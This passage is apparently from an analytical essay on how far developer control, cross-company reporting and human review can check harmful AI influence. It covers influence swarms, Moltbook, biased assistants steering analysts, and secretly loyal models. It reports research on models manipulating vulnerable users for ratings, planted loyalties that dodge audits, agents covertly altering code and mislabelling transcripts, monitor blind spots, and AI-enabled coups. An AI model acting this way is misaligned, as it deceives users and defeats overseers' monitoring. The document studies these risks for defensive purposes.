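|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 92 |
| 50% | About 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Companies could easily all miss the same problems. They might all rely on complaints to detect something that users enjoy, or all screen messages with the same language model.

Forecasting research suggests that using several AI systems as checks may help less than hoped. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different developers' models also make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect proportion.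 One of these models was GPT-4o, which is now old, and forecasting events is a different task from spotting manipulation.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since some questions are hard for nearly every model. That is a good reason not to attribute all the agreement to shared training, but the checks fail together whatever the cause.

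Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing safeguards that fail in different circumstances, even if each is less reliable on its own. In the example with a completely shared blind spot, adding a fourth company that uses the same check would leave the miss rate at 10%, while adding a user survey that independently caught only half of the problems would cut it to 5%.

When the campaign uses all three companies' models, all three companies have to act to stop it. Suppose each has a 90% chance of noticing the campaign, their failures are independent, and each acts only on what it finds itself. All three will notice 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about 73%, so in the other 27% of cases at least one model keeps running. If the first company to notice warns the others, and they act on the warning, the campaign escapes only when all three miss it, which happens once in a thousand cases. Warnings don't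 help when the companies share a blind spot, because none of them has anything to report.

### Conventions that nobody proposed

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether copies of a language model would settle on a common rule without a leader. In the main experiment, 24 copies met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both copies in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

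Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also settled on one letter. Some letters won more often than others, and testing a single copy did not always reveal which. Given only Q and M, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By its third meeting, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups tended to adopt M. A developer could therefore test one copy at a time, find no preference, and release a model that develops one in groups.

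The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% case was a group of 48, where about one agent was enough, so some agent groups could be very easy for an outsider to steer.

The game rewarded agents for agreeing on a letter and nobody lost by it, so their agreement wasn't collusion. Agents with conflicting goals might not agree as readily. Each group also ran on a single model, so one developer could have stopped it. Ashery and colleagues left groups that mix models to later work.

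### AI accounts in political debate

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a more dangerous kind of group, the "malicious AI swarm". Its agents would keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human supervision. The researchers worry mainly about false consensus, because people may change their minds when many apparently independent strangers agree.

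Older influence campaigns often failed to reach many people. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence American voters on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits of human staff. But cheaper, faster posting would not by itself reach more people, so a swarm of AI accounts would also have to be better than older campaigns at getting into communities.

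In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report that there was still no clear evidence in October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expect people and AI systems to run such campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and access to accounts.

The best evidence on how AI accounts might coordinate comes from a simulation. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 AI agents on an imitation of Twitter. They told ten of them to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. There were three versions:

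| What the ten campaigners had | Their re-shares that went to one another | Original posts with the hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 82% | 42% |
| A common goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 47% |
| Regular strategy votes as well | 94% | 54% |

Having a list of teammates helped the campaigners coordinate nearly as much as voting did, so a platform that looked only for planning sessions could miss a well-coordinated group.

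The first row is more surprising because those agents had no list of teammates, yet 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. Choosing among the other 49 accounts at random would have given about 18%. The agents were probably just re-sharing posts that used their hashtag, so a shared instruction can produce much of what looks like a conspiracy.

The coordination had a modest effect on the simulated public. Ordinary users re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first version and 1.19 times in the third, but they commented no more often and the audience was no more diverse. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times and used language models as the public, so the results don't show how real voters would respond.

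### Who was talking on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Security researchers then found that about 17,000 people were behind those agents, an average of 88 agents each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents and found that activity and popularity were distributed among them much as they are in human online communities.

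*The Moltbook Illusion* used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. The software behind most agents runs them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests a person is intervening. The paper measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores 1.3.

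Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous (a score below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), and 29.9% as unclear. None of the six famous themes that the study traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. An agent may post irregularly because its owner turns the computer off at night. Regular timing doesn't show that an agent acts independently either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some posts may come from people imitating agents.

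The study's main test of its method was a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts active in the first six hours after the shutdown, as one would expect if attentive owners returned first. But the study also found an unusually high share of regular posters over the next few days, and attributed this to those agents not needing manual reconnection. The two explanations can't both be right, because the first depends on owners having to reconnect their agents by hand. There is still good evidence that people shaped much of Moltbook, but it comes more from the ownership figures and the instruction files than from the timing of posts.

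Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and the study concludes that one operator ran all four. To a casual reader, they would have looked like four agents working together.

Moltbook's agents showed few signs of planning together. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of its posts in return about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation.

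The shutdown also showed that a shared meeting place can be useful for control. Every agent lost access to Moltbook at once, whichever company had made its model, although owners could still run their agents elsewhere. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), so a company that also develops AI models can now shut it down.

### Reports, identifiers and contacts

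Each developer sees only what customers do with its own model, and each platform sees only its own accounts, but they could combine what they know by sharing incident reports. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified reports. They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, with a way to correct false alarms.

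A useful report would include enough detail, such as sample posts and times, for other companies to search their own records. They should do that search before banning anyone, or one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned everywhere. They should also keep their own detection methods. If everyone adopted the first company's detector, they would all miss whatever it misses.

Identifiers for agents would make those searches much faster, and Perez cites proposals for them. The charity's donation agent, for example, could attach a code to each post that identifies the charity and the model, with a digital signature from the developer to prevent forgery. A platform that found a harmful post would know whom to contact, and the developer could check the charity's other agents. On Moltbook, a code for each owner would have shown at once that the average owner had 88 agents. The code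 wouldn't need to show the owner's name to the public.

Someone running an open-weight model could leave the code off. Platforms could refuse automated posts without the code, but the operator could then pass the posts off as human-written, and platforms would again have to detect bots.

Agreeing on contacts in advance is the easiest of these measures. If a developer stops its own model and then spends a day finding the right person at each of two rivals, one after the other, the last model will run for two days longer than the first. The companies could settle who answers urgent reports at night, what evidence they need and how quickly they must reply. They could also agree to pause a suspicious account for a few hours while each checks its own records. A developer may hesitate to ban a paying customer based only on a competitor's report, but a short pause is easier to accept and reverse.

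## Developers who will not or cannot use their control

A list of contacts helps a developer that wants to act on a warning. In some forms of developer capture, the developer doesn't want to act, because it earns money from the behaviour that needs correcting or because its owner asked for that behaviour. In others, the developer would be willing to act but doesn't see the fault, because its staff trust the model or depend on it to check its own work.

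### Revenue from engagement

If a company earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot, it loses money by making the chatbot less absorbing. Nobody at the company has to intend harm, because an adviser that seeks approval can benefit from making people rely on it, as in Oberman's model. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained language models on user feedback. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings while behaving properly with everyone else.

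A developer could easily miss this. If one user in 50 is vulnerable, a tester who reads 100 random conversations will see only about two from vulnerable users, and the average rating will look excellent.

The experiment shows what training can produce, but not what a company does when it finds out. OpenAI's record is mixed. It quickly rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, but later restored GPT-4o when users protested. How a company makes money probably matters too. One that sells advertising can earn from every extra minute of use, whereas one that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the extra computing and mainly needs customers to renew. The best evidence would be records of decisions in which a safety measure threatened to drive users away, but outsiders rarely see those.

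### Owners and governments with views to promote

An owner who wants a chatbot to favour certain opinions can have someone edit its system prompt, as xAI's changes to Grok showed in 2025. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's opinions unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone asking for it, and an owner who likes the result has little reason to look for the cause.

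Governments can impose their preferences on many developers at once. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the authorities can suspend services that don't comply. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A company that refuses to meet those standards loses only the government's business.

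Some government direction is reasonable, such as a ban on generating sexual images of children. People can at least read a published rule and argue about it, but the government never released the directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

### How far a biased assistant moves people

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the company's researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professional analysts. The analysts worked with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and to recommend expanding or ending it.

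*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt gave the agent its side and told it to argue honestly, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

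The agent also had a randomly chosen side on the final recommendation. That shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance in a trial this small. But the agent's positions on the four choices of method were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who wanted a particular policy might therefore do better to bias the assistant's technical advice than its conclusions, and few readers of a report would notice.

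Both answers were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that experts would follow the agent into a mistake. The cooperative was also fictional, so the analysts had less reason to resist the agent than they would in their own work. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

In a larger experiment, AI advisers did steer people towards worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes the work of Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues, who had 233 people consult AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. Some advisers were neutral, and others had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The hidden instruction increased preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage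 points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. The researchers also gave some of the biased advisers established influence tactics. In the financial decisions, 79% of the people who consulted these advisers still called them helpful, compared with 87% of those whose biased advisers lacked the tactics.

By contrast, eight weeks of quiet argument about universal basic income barely changed the views of people who already had a position. In the two experiments with large effects, people were asking for help with an immediate choice. A captured developer probably has more power over such choices than over political convictions.

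### Loyalties hidden in the model

A developer can't detect a loyalty in a model's weights as easily as it can read its own system prompt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor might be an executive at the company, or a foreign state that has tampered with the training. In the second case, the developer would gladly correct the model if it knew about the loyalty.

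In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow loyalty to a politician in small open-weight models. Outside testing rarely detected it, while checks of the training data did better. Developers hold their training data and outside auditors usually don't, so the person who planted a loyalty may be among those best placed to find it.

Researchers made these models on purpose. Kwon and colleagues' closest example from a deployed model is a habit of consulting one person's views, which is much milder than secretly working for that person. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench to test which auditing methods work. It contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't disclose when asked, including secret geopolitical loyalties in some of them. An auditor who does well on AuditBench may still miss kinds of loyalty that the benchmark's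 makers didn't think of.

### When the model helps to judge itself

Developers increasingly build and test their models with the help of other models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies had published by November. According to these figures, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic does not report that Claude runs any measured part of this research entirely alone.

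Writing code is different from judging a model, and people can test code they didn't write. The greater difficulty is that AI agents also generate the data for safety tests, then filter and summarize the results. As a result, much of the evidence for deciding whether to hold back a model has passed through other models.

People directly check very little of what AI systems do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read roughly one in a million or fewer. Most of the rest must be routine, and reading it all would waste time. But AI systems filter and summarize the flagged material before people see it, so the 50 are not a random sample, which could be useful even at that size. If the filters have the same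 blind spot as the model, the transcripts that show the fault will never be among those people read.

A sudden problem could also overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, they would need 100 weeks to clear them at their usual rate, although a company would presumably bring in more people. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

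There is some evidence that models could exploit this position. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened later. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard alignment tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Together, these findings mean that a good test result is less reassuring than it looks, though neither shows that a company's present models are sabotaging its research.

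Refusing the models' help would also have drawbacks. Anthropic reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A developer that banned AI from safety research might end up with less neutral evidence and less safety.

The companies are fairly open about the problem. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". The same month, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI could "move so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening". That July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Yet the companies keep delegating more work to their AI systems, partly because people slow it down. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting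 for a human.

A developer can't judge its model neutrally if it relies on that model for the evidence. It can recover some independence by having people read a random sample that no AI has filtered. It can also use another company's model as a check, though this would be only partly independent, since models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

### Coups and gradual disempowerment

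Two well-known arguments take the idea of developer capture much further. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, but AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him. Someone could plant secret loyalties in systems that the army and government later adopt. Or a few people could reserve for themselves the AI systems best at strategy, hacking and weapons design. An executive at an AI company is well placed to do either of the last two, and would also be among the people able to switch the systems off.

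The logic about cooperation is sound, but the argument depends on AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials across a whole state, and no state has handed its army to them. The experiments on secret loyalties also involve small models that misbehave under narrow conditions. To stage a coup, a plotter would need a loyalty that survived retraining and made thousands of copies act together at the right moment. The argument still should not be dismissed, because several precautions, such as requiring two people to approve a change, are easy to take.

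*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work instead, institutions depend less on people, who then have less power to influence them through votes and purchases. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Institutions that keep people involved may lose out to competitors that don't, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation.

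A developer today may correct a chatbot because customers complain or employees object. If most of the developer's customers were other companies' AI agents, and AI did most of its work, it would hear fewer complaints from customers and employees. It could still switch the system off, but it would have less reason to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that institutions stay decent mainly because of self-interest. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work or fight again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because most people think it right. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes might count for less in an automated economy, but that is a prediction. Their own figures show that labour's share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

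The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that competition reduces human involvement at AI companies. A company's dependence on people doesn't always help either, because the customers it needs may be those most attached to a harmful model, as with GPT-4o.

### The power to filter is power over opinion

Even a developer that escapes every kind of capture and uses its controls conscientiously decides which arguments a billion people will hear from their assistant and which ones count as manipulation. Relying on developer control as a check means trusting a few companies with a power over public opinion that many people would not give to a government.

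Even a tiny effect could matter at that scale. If opinions on an issue followed a bell curve, with half of the population on each side, moving everyone by 0.034 standard deviations, as in the eight-week experiment, would shift about 1.4% of them to the other side, or nearly 14 million people out of a billion. The true effect could be zero, and a billion people would not all discuss the same issue with the same model, but even a fraction of that shift would be valuable to someone trying to influence public opinion.

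Influence over experts might be harder to see. Suppose two research methods are equally popular among 100 teams. If the teams all start using an assistant that recommends the first, and follow it as often as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did, 86 of them will choose that method and everyone else will think the field has reached a consensus.

The objection applies less to some controls than to others. Withdrawing a model or limiting the length of conversations is easy to notice and doesn't push users toward an opinion. Editing a prompt or retraining a model can push them toward one, and they may never find out. A society that relies on developers to limit AI's influence should therefore be more comfortable with the blunt controls than with the subtle ones, even though the subtle ones inconvenience fewer users. It can't avoid the problem by forbidding subtle controls, because a developer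 has to train its model to respond to political questions in some way.

### Remedies

Publishing system prompts is easy and would expose an instruction like the one in the analysts' trial, but not a preference the model learned in training. A published prompt may also differ from what the model receives, as xAI's account of Grok's revived instructions in July 2025 illustrates.

Outside auditors can look deeper if the company lets them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but the public version omitted most of the decisive evidence. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through. Auditors who depend on a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms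 with it. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, is one such auditor and has tested monitoring systems for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant known faults in AI agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. People are more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, and a bad score would be especially informative.

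Employees may see problems that auditors can't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. As passed, it defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who discovers that the company has been nudging users towards its owner's politics would have difficulty showing that this fits the definition. Legal protection also won't prompt reports from staff who trust the model so much that they see nothing to report.

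Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to misuse the controls. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends access controls, code review, approval by several people, and logs that investigators can examine later. Such rules could have stopped the lone employees whom xAI blamed for Grok's prompt changes. They are much weaker against an owner who appoints all the approvers.

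Group decisions can also fail if everyone with a vote consults the same model. Suppose that three managers each follow its advice 86% of the time, independently of one another. If the majority decides, the group will follow the advice about 95% of the time, more often than a single manager would. If all three have to approve, they will approve what the model recommends only 64% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a better rule for approving something risky, such as turning off a monitor, but it would be a bad rule for withdrawing a harmful model, because one manager could block the withdrawal.

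Some decisions should stay with people however good the models become. Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 filing that it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which ones. A public list of those decisions would let outsiders notice when the company removed one.

Competition lets users switch to another system when an owner's bias is obvious. It helps less when the bias is hidden. In the experiment with hidden instructions, most people were satisfied with advisers that had misled them. Competition also rewards the company with the most absorbing product and the fewest human reviewers. Competitors may help more by inspecting each other's models than by giving users an alternative. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment problems, and each had a commercial reason to search thoroughly.
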